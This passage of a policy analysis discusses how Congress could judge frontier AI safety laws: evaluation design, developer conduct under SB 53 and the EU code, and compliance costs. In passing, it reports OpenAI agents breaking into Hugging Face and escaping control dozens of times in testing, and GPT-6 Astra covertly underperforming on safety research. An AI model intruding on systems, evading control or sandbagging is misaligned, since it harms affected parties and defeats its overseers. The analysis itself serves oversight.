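A government body could avoid many of these problems by running the same tests on every major model throughout the law's term. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate because it has already tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI. But the June draft would terminate the Center after three years, so Congress would have to extend the Center for the tests to continue.

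The agency should write its own tests and never publish them. Questions can still leak, because a developer could keep a copy of anything a tester sends to its servers. The agency could hold some questions in reserve and introduce a few each year. If a model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

Retesting old models with the current method would show how much of a change in scores comes from the method. Suppose a 2027 model scores 30 percent and a 2029 model, tested with better tools, scores 70 percent. If the 2027 model scores 45 percent with those same tools, then 15 of the 40 points came from the tools. Developers would have to keep retired models available to the agency for these tests. The agency would also have to record exactly which version it tested, because different versions can have the same name. AISI, for example,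 got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

Each model should take the capability tests at two budgets. One should stay fixed so that results can be compared from year to year. The other should be larger, high enough that scores stop rising, to get closer to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI is trying to work out how large that second budget has to be.

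Evaluators should test safeguards separately, with the developer's filters switched on. Suppose a 2027 model can do 40 percent of a set of harmful tasks with its filters off, and testers can get it to do 10 percent with them on. If the figures for a 2029 model are 90 and 3 percent, the underlying danger has grown but the public version gives attackers less help. Capability scores alone would show only the increase in danger. To link the improvement in safeguards to the law, the agency would also need results from before the duties began, and ideally from developers the law doesn't cover.

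Attack methods improve as well. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that could break the best-defended systems. A safeguard tested with such a technique will look weaker than an identical one tested a year earlier, so the agency should also try new attacks on old models.

Every result should come with a margin of error. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap widely, from about 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview and 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5. AISI acknowledges similar weaknesses in its estimates of task length, which rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

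### Replacing a test without losing the trend

A fixed set of tests could become useless within a year or two. AISI's hacking exercises are already close to that point, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the smaller token budget. The agency would have to add harder tests, but a score of 70 percent on a new test can't be compared directly with 70 percent on an old one.

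If the agency replaces a test, it can keep scores comparable by giving both the old and new tests to the same models for a while. Exam boards use a similar method to compare scores on different versions of a school exam. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a 2027 model scores 50 percent on the old test and 12 percent on the new one, and a 2028 model scores 73 percent and 27 percent. In both cases, the odds of success are about 7.3 times as high on the old test. The agency can then multiply later models' odds on the new test by 7.3 to place them on the old scale.

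| Model (illustrative) | Old test | New test | Odds of success on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 12% | 1 |
| 2028 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 2029 | 95% | 73% | 20 |
| 2030 | 98% | 88% | 54 |

The last two models score almost the same on the old test but clearly differently on the new one. Linking the two tests shows how much progress both models represent since 2027.

Some of the models that take both the old and new tests must score near the middle on both, because scores near 0 or 100 percent give very imprecise odds. If scores rise as quickly as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, new models will meet this condition only briefly. Keeping old models also helps, because the agency can give a 2029 test to a 2027 or 2028 model long after newer models have begun scoring near 100 percent on the old test.

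The method also assumes that both tests measure the same skill and that the factor of 7.3 holds for later models. This is doubtful because AI progress is uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. The agency should therefore link the tests using several models from different companies, check whether they all give about the same factor, and report the spread. Each field needs a separate series, because a link between two hacking tests is much easier to defend than one between a hacking test and a biology test. Some error is tolerable when the changes are this large. In the example, the odds rise 54-fold in three years, and they would still rise at least 37-fold if the link were off by 30 percent.

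## Changes in developers' conduct

A safety rule can reduce risk only by changing what developers do. Catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to show whether a rule works, so a change in conduct is the closest available evidence. Developers might publish safety frameworks, test models before release, bring in outside testers or report incidents faster. Congress would need to know whether they did these things because of the rule or would have done them anyway.

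The evidence so far comes mostly from California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

### What developers were already doing

Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily from 2023 on, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so by November 2025. In a finding in SB 53, quoted in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislature said that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks but that their reporting was inconsistent.

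*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the toughest state proposals failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" passed. Compliance with such a law can be high from the start even if no company changes its conduct. The number of published frameworks is therefore a poor measure of SB 53's effect on the leading developers. It is a better measure of the law's effect on companies that had not promised to publish one or had broken that promise.

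The law may also stop developers from withdrawing their safety frameworks. When frameworks were voluntary, a developer could withdraw one at any time, but a large developer that did so now would break California law. Comparing conduct before and after the law would miss this effect, because the framework would exist in both periods.

The content of the frameworks has more room to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Scoring later versions the same way would show whether companies were promising more, but not whether they kept their promises.

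### Comparisons that the laws allow

Different rules took effect at different times and for different companies, so a reviewer can make at least three comparisons.

| Comparison | What to measure | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 | Tests done before each release, and time taken to report incidents | Voluntary commitments, and public pressure after incidents |
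| Companies that signed the EU code and companies that didn't | Use of outside testers | Companies that already do the work are more likely to sign |
| Developers above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold | Whether they publish a framework and follow it | Bigger companies have more staff and attract more scrutiny |

### Before and after SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect, and companies may have started preparing at once. A baseline from December 2025 could already include part of the law's effect, so reviewers should use one from before the signing.

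*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed study of changes over time, covers the public frameworks of 12 developers and traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu also checked whether each company's account of a revision described what had changed. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying its framework, so these accounts might have become more informative in 2026.

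On average, companies did not identify changes more clearly in revisions made after the start of 2026. They failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in five revisions afterward. But the two periods cover mostly different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and the share rose from 56 to 67 percent for Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 percent for Google DeepMind. Zhu accepts that so few revisions can't support a causal claim. The study also relied on AI models to classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the results.

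xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. Zhu doesn't call this a breach of SB 53, and the statute doesn't define "material modification," but a reviewer could ask the company about it.

The clearest sign of SB 53's influence is a separate compliance framework that Anthropic first issued in December 2025. In it, Anthropic promises a justification within 30 days of any material update. The wording is nearly the same as the law's and is hard to explain otherwise. Reviewers should look for other practices that a law specifically requires and that companies had little other reason to adopt.

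The same reasoning can rule out SB 53 as the cause of a change. Several developers added sections on harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025. The EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation, but CSIS doesn't list manipulation among the risks in the American state bills, so SB 53 probably didn't prompt those sections.

Outside testing is another useful check on whether SB 53 changed developers' conduct, because the law does not require it. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 but later removed it, leaving only a duty to disclose whether a developer had used them. In 2026 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If outside testing increased that year, SB 53 is an unlikely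 cause. If it increased as much as the practices SB 53 does require, a general trend may explain both increases.

Public pressure is the biggest problem for comparisons that run past July 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and began rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials had said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but in a comparison of 2025 with the whole of 2026, these changes would still look like effects of the law. Reviewers could use only the first half of 2026, but six months may include just one or two major releases from each developer.

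New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will allow a similar comparison from January 2027. If developers began notifying officials in two days instead of ten, the deadline would be a plausible cause. But some may already report faster because of what happened in July.

### Signatories of the European code

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, compared the transparency of models from companies that had and hadn't signed the EU code. The signatories' 18 models scored 27.6 on average and the other 21 scored 26.3. Almost all of this small gap came from one area, information about how to use and deploy the model. The 18 models came from just four companies, so the effective sample is much smaller than 18. The comparison group also probably included more open-weight models, whose release necessarily reveals a lot about their design.

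A larger gap between companies that signed and those that didn't would not have shown that signing changed anything, because companies choose whether to sign. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign, so the comparison can at best show what the code adds to the Act.

Individual companies do not fit the expected pattern well. Meta refused to sign, while Mistral, a French developer, signed. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies on safety, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and Mistral came last. The index credited Meta with a more detailed framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. California's law may have contributed to Meta's improvement, in which case a nonsignatory looks better because of a different rule.

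### Either side of a threshold

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 53, like the June draft, requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework. Few companies that can afford to train a frontier model have revenue near that threshold, so there are few developers just above and just below it to compare.

Following one company as its revenue passes $500 million may be more informative. If it publishes its first framework that year and a similar company still below that threshold does not, the duty to publish one is a likely reason. Growth could also be the reason, since larger customers and investors may ask for a framework too.

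### Why five developers are too few

Economists often evaluate a law with a difference-in-differences estimate. They take the change among the companies a law covers and subtract the change over the same period among companies it doesn't cover. The difference estimates the law's effect, provided both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The Future of Life Institute's grades show how unreliable this can be with only a few companies. Eight companies appear in both its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December before SB 53 took effect, and the July 2026 edition. Suppose SB 53 affected the five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but not the three Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). The grades convert to a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

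| | Average change, American companies | Average change, Chinese companies | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | −0.08 | −0.30 | +0.22 |
| Safety framework grade | +0.04 | +0.23 | −0.19 |

The law appears to help on one measure and hurt on the other, but neither estimate is strong evidence of its effect. The first estimate is positive only because the Chinese companies' scores fell further, and the index added two indicators between editions, on safety incidents and military use. The negative estimate comes from a single company, Alibaba Cloud, whose grade rose from an F to a D- even though it didn't publish a framework.

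Chance could easily produce results like these. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight companies as the comparison group, and six of them give an overall effect of at least +0.22. Even if the law did nothing, a randomly chosen comparison group would produce an estimate that large about 11 percent of the time.

With only five developers, the problem is worse. If a law covered three of them, there would be ten possible groups of three, so even if all three improved more than the other two, that result would have a one in ten probability by chance alone. This misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. More years of data wouldn't help much, because a company's conduct in one year depends heavily on the year before. Developers also copy each other and tend to use one policy everywhere, so a law can change the conduct of companies it doesn't cover.

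### Accusations and enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. It said OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them.

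OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that this one couldn't. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

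The dispute was about the meaning of a passage OpenAI had written itself. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Until a court or regulator decides, legislators can't treat the case as either a breach or a success. But they can learn from it that SB 53 gives companies a reason to write more clearly or to promise less.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said the company took misalignment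 seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. But Bonta could have sued under the older laws even if SB 53 had never passed, so the suit is weak evidence that SB 53 made enforcement possible. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known in early December.

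### Records, interviews and whistleblowers

With so few companies, a reviewer can learn more by investigating how each one made its decisions. Suppose a developer ran a new biology test before releasing a model in March 2026. SB 53 probably didn't cause the test if a plan from early 2025 already included it, but probably did if the test first appears in an October 2025 memo listing the new law's requirements. Test schedules, budget requests and drafts of the framework could settle such questions. Routine records are the most trustworthy, because a company that expects a renewal vote has a reason to praise or blame the law in its memos.

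Internal records can also correct the public account. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, but according to the complaint, the company told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

Getting such records can take a long time. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By mid-November, according to the complaint, the company had supplied little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A congressional committee that waited until the last months before a sunset might get nothing useful in time.

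Interviews can uncover decisions that left no record. For example, an engineer might remember that managers wanted to cut a week of testing until a lawyer pointed out that the published framework required that testing. Current employees may want to please their employer and former ones may have a grievance, so interviewers should put the same questions to both groups at every company and ask for dates and names that someone can check.

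Whistleblowers can reveal conduct that a company is hiding, but SB 53 protects relatively few of them. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who saw a colleague skip a required test might not qualify. A lack of whistleblower reports is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying.

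### Longer frameworks and safer models

A company can improve its compliance documents without making its models safer. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits.

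A small edit can matter more than many added pages. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version kept the phrase but dropped the example and the dates. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies' own reports of compliance aren't enough to show that their conduct has changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey answers. But the July 2026 index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions.

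Even real testing doesn't guarantee that a company can control its models. The July index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, using evidence collected up to June 3. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. The ranking may still have been fair, since OpenAI could have tested its models more thoroughly than its competitors did.

Reviewers should check what happened after each required test. They could count how often a result led a developer to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or fix a fault, and ask whether the developer would have run that test without the law. If three years of tests never changed a decision, the models may all have been safe or the tests may have been a formality. An auditor could find out which by giving the developer's safety team a model with a known dangerous flaw and seeing whether the usual process would stop its release.

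## What the rules cost

A safety rule that changes what developers do will usually cost them money. Even a rule that changes nothing else can add costs, because developers still have to document their existing practices. Congress needs a yearly figure for these costs to use the break-even formula, but so far it has little evidence on which to base one.

### Six kinds of cost

Staff and paperwork are the most visible costs. Engineers run the required tests, lawyers decide whether an incident is reportable, and managers update the safety framework. Audit fees are separate because they go to an outside organization, but the time employees spend answering the auditor's questions is a staff cost.

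Running the regulator also costs money. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the June draft's $100 million a year to cover the forecast costs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with a generous margin. But the Center would also evaluate foreign models and develop ways to detect AI-generated content, so only part of its budget is a cost of the frontier rules. The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Center recover its costs through fees on auditors and large developers, so adding those fees to the Center's budget would count the same money twice.

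Developers don't get a bill for the other three costs. A required test may delay a release, and a company may decide not to build a frontier model because of the rules. Disclosure can also create a security risk, since an auditor with access to a developer's unredacted records gives thieves another target. Suppose this access raises the yearly chance of a theft by 0.1 percentage points, and a theft would do $10 billion in harm. The expected cost is then $10 million a year, even though the company's accounts would show nothing in most years. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this risk by letting developers restrict compliance auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on the premises.

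Fines shouldn't count toward the cost of the rules, because a company can avoid them by complying. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. That change didn't reduce the cost of complying.

### What developers would have spent anyway

Because the leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, much of what they spend on safety isn't a cost of the rules. CSIS cites research from Oxford that found companies' frameworks have much in common with the EU code of practice.

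Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on work that a federal rule requires. If it would have spent $24 million of that voluntarily and another $4 million to satisfy European rules, the federal rule costs it $2 million a year. Letting the rule lapse would save the company that amount, not the $30 million that a lobbyist could truthfully say it spends on activities the rule covers.

The amount a developer would spend without the rule can also change. If competition would have led the same developer to cut its voluntary spending from $24 million to $15 million by the third year, the cost of the rule rises from $2 million to $11 million. The extra $9 million pays for safety work that would otherwise have stopped, so it is also evidence that the rule has an effect.

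Estimates of a rule's costs and benefits should make the same assumption about what developers would have done without it. If they would have done all the same testing anyway, neither the benefits nor the costs of that testing should be attributed to the rule. The remaining cost would be mostly paperwork and audits.

### The estimates so far

The most detailed official estimate of what it costs to comply with the EU AI Act dates from 2021, three years before the law took effect. Using a study it had commissioned, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk AI system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems are products such as hiring software. The rules for general-purpose models and the accompanying code of practice came later, so these figures are a poor guide to what the code costs a frontier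 developer.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization gets some funding from technology companies, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers who conducted the study objected that its highest estimate, a 17 percent overhead, applied only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how far companies already met them.

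Before the legislature passed SB 53, the expert group that advised Governor Newsom predicted in a draft report that incident reporting would impose "limited costs" on companies and the government, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May 2025 hearing. The prediction may well be right, but it includes no number to check against what companies later spent.

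The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which someone published through the chatbot Claude, estimates that compliance takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. This is weak evidence because the page is labeled as user-generated and unverified, and the analysis appears to cover the version of the law before New York amended it in March 2026.

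Official estimates often use the same method, multiplying hours by wages. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes California's assessment of a different set of rules, on automated decisions by businesses. The assessment assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000 per business in the first year. Its analysts based the hours partly on their understanding of how much the rules would change and partly on what industry experts told them about related rules.

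The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed hourly rate. At California's rate, the chatbot's first-year estimate for the RAISE Act is $190,000 to $255,000. If lawyers did the work at $500 an hour, it would be $1.05 million to $1.4 million. Neither range includes the cost of a delayed release.

### Which way forecasts err

Regulators in other fields have more often overestimated a rule's total cost than underestimated it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly environmental and workplace safety rules, with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

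This doesn't justify discounting every forecast. The same researchers found that federal environmental and workplace regulators overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it. Total costs came in low largely because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. Sometimes this was because companies didn't fully comply. When a rule achieved less, its benefits were probably smaller than expected too. If a frontier AI rule costs half of what Congress expected, legislators should check whether developers found a cheaper way to comply or did only half the required work.

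Regulators can also underestimate the cost of audit rules. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission predicted that this would cost each company an average of about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, found that companies had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year, almost 50 times as much.

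The comparison exaggerates the error because the official forecast left out the outside auditor's fee and covered companies of all sizes, while the survey covered mostly large ones. The companies' own association also collected the answers. Even so, the forecast was far too low for large companies. Their costs fell in later years as they and their auditors learned what was necessary.

The audits in the two House proposals resemble section 404 more than a pollution limit, because both proposals require auditors to assess a developer's internal controls. Auditors who fear losing their licenses may check more than they need to. The first year of audits will therefore probably cost more than later years, and perhaps more than anyone forecasts. For a renewal vote, the most recent year's costs are a better guide than the average since enactment.

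### Ten million dollars in a frontier budget

Even an expensive compliance program would cost little compared with what the largest developers spend on AI. To count as "very large" under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer must spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year. If compliance cost such a company $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be at most 0.3 percent of its average yearly AI spending.

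The share would be larger for smaller companies. A developer that barely qualifies as "large" spends $1 billion over three years, so the same program would cost 3 percent of its yearly AI spending. Its program should be cheaper because it doesn't need the adequacy assessments, but some costs don't shrink with the company, such as legal work, since a framework for one model takes almost as much of it as a framework for five.

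### Delay and missing competitors

The strongest objection to these percentages is that paperwork may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose a new model would be worth $3 billion a year more to its users and developer than the model it replaces. A two-week delay would then cost about $115 million, more than the $10 million-a-year program would cost over 11 years. If the model would have helped scientists find a drug sooner, the loss could be much larger.

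Only part of a developer's loss is a loss to the country. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model for two weeks, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. The public loses the most when a rule slows every developer at once, or when it slows the only one with a particular capability.

Under the proposals' ordinary duties, a developer doesn't need government approval to release a model. It has to publish a report on the model by the day of release, but it can prepare most of that report while training and testing continue. A delay is more likely if the developer's own framework requires a test that takes weeks and can't start until the model is finished. Emergency orders, however, can block a release. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for more than four months, even if neither order is renewed.

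Developers can also face delays without a standing rule. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because the order was so complicated to apply. Cato argues that predictable requirements could help innovation by replacing such improvised decisions. If so, a safety law might reduce delay overall, but this depends on whether officials would stop using other powers once the law was in place. The FRONTIER Act would limit officials to its emergency orders when the concern is imminent catastrophic risk, while the June draft has no comparable limit.

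To measure delay, Congress would need to know when a model was otherwise ready for release and when the developer finished each required step. A three-week test causes no delay if the company needs those three weeks to install servers. Comparing release dates in different countries might help, but they can differ for many reasons. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, for example, reached the European Union in May 2024, ten months after its American release and before the EU AI Act was in force.

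Deterred entry is even harder to measure because companies that never start don't report anything. The clearest example is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Counting only the surviving companies' compliance costs would have missed these losses.

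The effect on frontier AI is likely to be smaller. The GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including people who could build an app in a few weeks, but training a frontier model already costs too much for most companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework and audit duties apply only to companies with both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup below those levels would still have to publish a report with each frontier model and report incidents, even if it had no revenue. The June draft would exempt it entirely.

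To judge whether the rules discourage new companies, reviewers could count how many train a model above the threshold each year and check whether an unusual number stop just below it. They could also ask investors about projects they turned down, although investors could easily exaggerate. A fall in new entrants wouldn't be enough to blame the law, since chip prices or the lead of existing companies could also explain it. If the number fell equally in countries without such rules, the law would be an unlikely cause.

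### One national rule or several state ones

Preemption could offset some of the cost of the federal duties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at laws like these, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The state laws overlap, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's "another unique state standard." The three states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and only Illinois requires outside evaluations.

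The saving from replacing these laws with a single federal law is easy to overestimate. Suppose complying with one state's law costs a developer $4 million a year, but each additional state adds only $1 million because the developer can reuse most of the work. Complying with three states' laws then costs $6 million a year. A federal law with the same duties as one of the state laws would cost $4 million, saving $2 million. Counting the full $4 million for each state would give a total of $12 million and a saving of $8 million, four times the correct figure.

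Companies can also reduce the cost by following the strictest rule everywhere. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, though its lawyers still have to check each state's definition of an incident. The Cato Institute expects companies to treat one state's law as a national standard in some cases. It objects that one state would then set policy for the rest, but this also means that compliance work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of states with rules.

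State laws already provide a way to avoid some duplicate reports. Cooley explains that New York lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state's regulator has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter, as long as New York gets copies of the reports. California has a similar mechanism. If a federal reporting duty qualified, developers could save much of the cost of duplicate reports without preemption. Only savings beyond that should count as a benefit of preemption.

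A federal law would not remove the European rules. According to CSIS, the EU code has four reporting deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, and the AI Act requires companies to keep compliance records for ten years. American laws generally require companies to keep records for a model's lifetime plus five years. A single national rule could increase total compliance costs if it required audits that most states don't.

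### When AI does the paperwork

Compliance could become much cheaper as AI improves. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that cost estimates based on human labor may be too high because AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks. They suggest that legislators could write "automatability triggers" into some laws, so that a duty takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply enough.

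This argument is strong for drafting reports, comparing state definitions and searching logs for incidents. Frontier developers also have better access to AI tools for this work than almost anyone else. Suppose a program cost $10 million in its first year, including $6 million for routine staff work. If AI cut that part by 80 percent, the program would cost $5.2 million a year. A legislator who used the first year's costs to predict the next three would expect almost twice the true amount.

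But AI would do less to reduce the other costs. An independent auditor would still have to take responsibility for a judgment, and a test that needs human volunteers would still take weeks. Paperwork that is cheap to produce may also be worth less. A company could produce a 500-page framework in an afternoon, and officials would need their own AI tools to find out whether it contained anything new.

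A developer can save money by using a model to produce evidence about the model's own safety, but the results would be less reliable if the model covertly underperformed, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. The developer would therefore have to spend some of the savings on checking the results.

### A cost form for every developer

Section 122 of the June draft requires the Government Accountability Office to report within a year on regulatory impediments to AI innovation, including rules that affect the ability of "companies of all sizes to compete." The office must also recommend ways to speed up innovation.

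The draft's frontier title doesn't require a matching study of what its safety rules achieve. The closest equivalent is the Center director's yearly report of recommendations. Congress could therefore receive an independent account of the obstacles to innovation but not of the risks that the rules had reduced. The report on obstacles would also come too early to include the cost of developers' framework and audit duties, because it is due within a year of enactment, which is when those duties begin. Under the FRONTIER Act, the office would study only the market for auditors.

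Neither proposal requires developers to report what they spend on compliance. Congress could fix this by requiring every large developer to file a short form each year.

| Item | What the developer reports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | Hours and pay for each duty, with setup costs separate | Timesheets and payroll |
| Audit fees | Payments to each auditor | The auditor's own revenue records |
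| Delay | Date each model was otherwise ready, and date each required step ended | Internal release schedules |
| Disclosure | Leaks or break-ins involving material prepared for officials or auditors | Incident records |
| Earlier practice | Spending on the same work before the law passed | Old budgets and plans |
| Overlap | Costs that a state or foreign law would impose anyway | Filings under those laws |

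Developers should file the first form before the duties begin, when it is easier to establish what they already do. Some of the information is already available or soon would be. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds count money spent on security and evaluation, so a company near a threshold would have to track that spending to know which duties applied to it. Licensed auditors would have to disclose their sources of revenue, and officials could compare these with the fees developers report.

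Companies that want the law to lapse have a reason to overstate their costs, and companies that want a reputation for safety may understate them. The Government Accountability Office could audit a few forms at random each year, with penalties for knowingly false entries. With so few developers, even industry totals could reveal one company's plans, so the public version might have to give ranges while Congress got the full figures.

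The form can't count companies that never entered the market, and it relies on judgment about what a developer would have done without the law. Reviewers should ask for a low and a high estimate of that baseline. If a rule is worth keeping even at the high estimate of its cost, they don't need to settle the baseline before the vote.

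## What past renewal votes rested on

Legislatures have often voted on whether to renew temporary laws in other fields. Five cases are especially useful: a liability scheme for nuclear accidents, a ban on some guns, security rules for chemical plants, American surveillance powers, and a European exception to privacy law. In each case, lawmakers had official evidence about the law or had ordered some. The cases can help show what evidence legislatures asked for, whether it arrived in time, and whether it was useful. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often evidence decides a renewal vote.

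### Nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after a reactor accident and ensures that money up to that amount is available. Each plant's owner buys private insurance. If the damage exceeds that insurance, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they could owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, which would bring the total to about $16.3 billion for one incident.

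Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years and has renewed it several times. When it extended the Act through 2025, it ordered two reports by the end of 2021, one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and one from the Department of Energy, which uses the Act to protect its own contractors. According to NRC's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), Congress wanted to know about the condition of the industry, the availability of private insurance and the state of knowledge about nuclear safety, "among other relevant factors."

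A count of accidents would have been much less useful. The most expensive American reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments, all from private insurance. The shared fund has never paid anything, so a legislator who looked only at past claims would conclude that nobody needed it.

The subjects Congress chose can change even if no accident occurs. If private insurers became willing to cover a $16 billion disaster, the fund would be harder to justify. If ten reactors closed, the fund would shrink by about $1.7 billion. If researchers learned that severe accidents were more likely than they thought, the cap might be too low. Legislators could ask similar questions about frontier AI, such as whether any insurer will cover a developer for catastrophic harm, and at what price.

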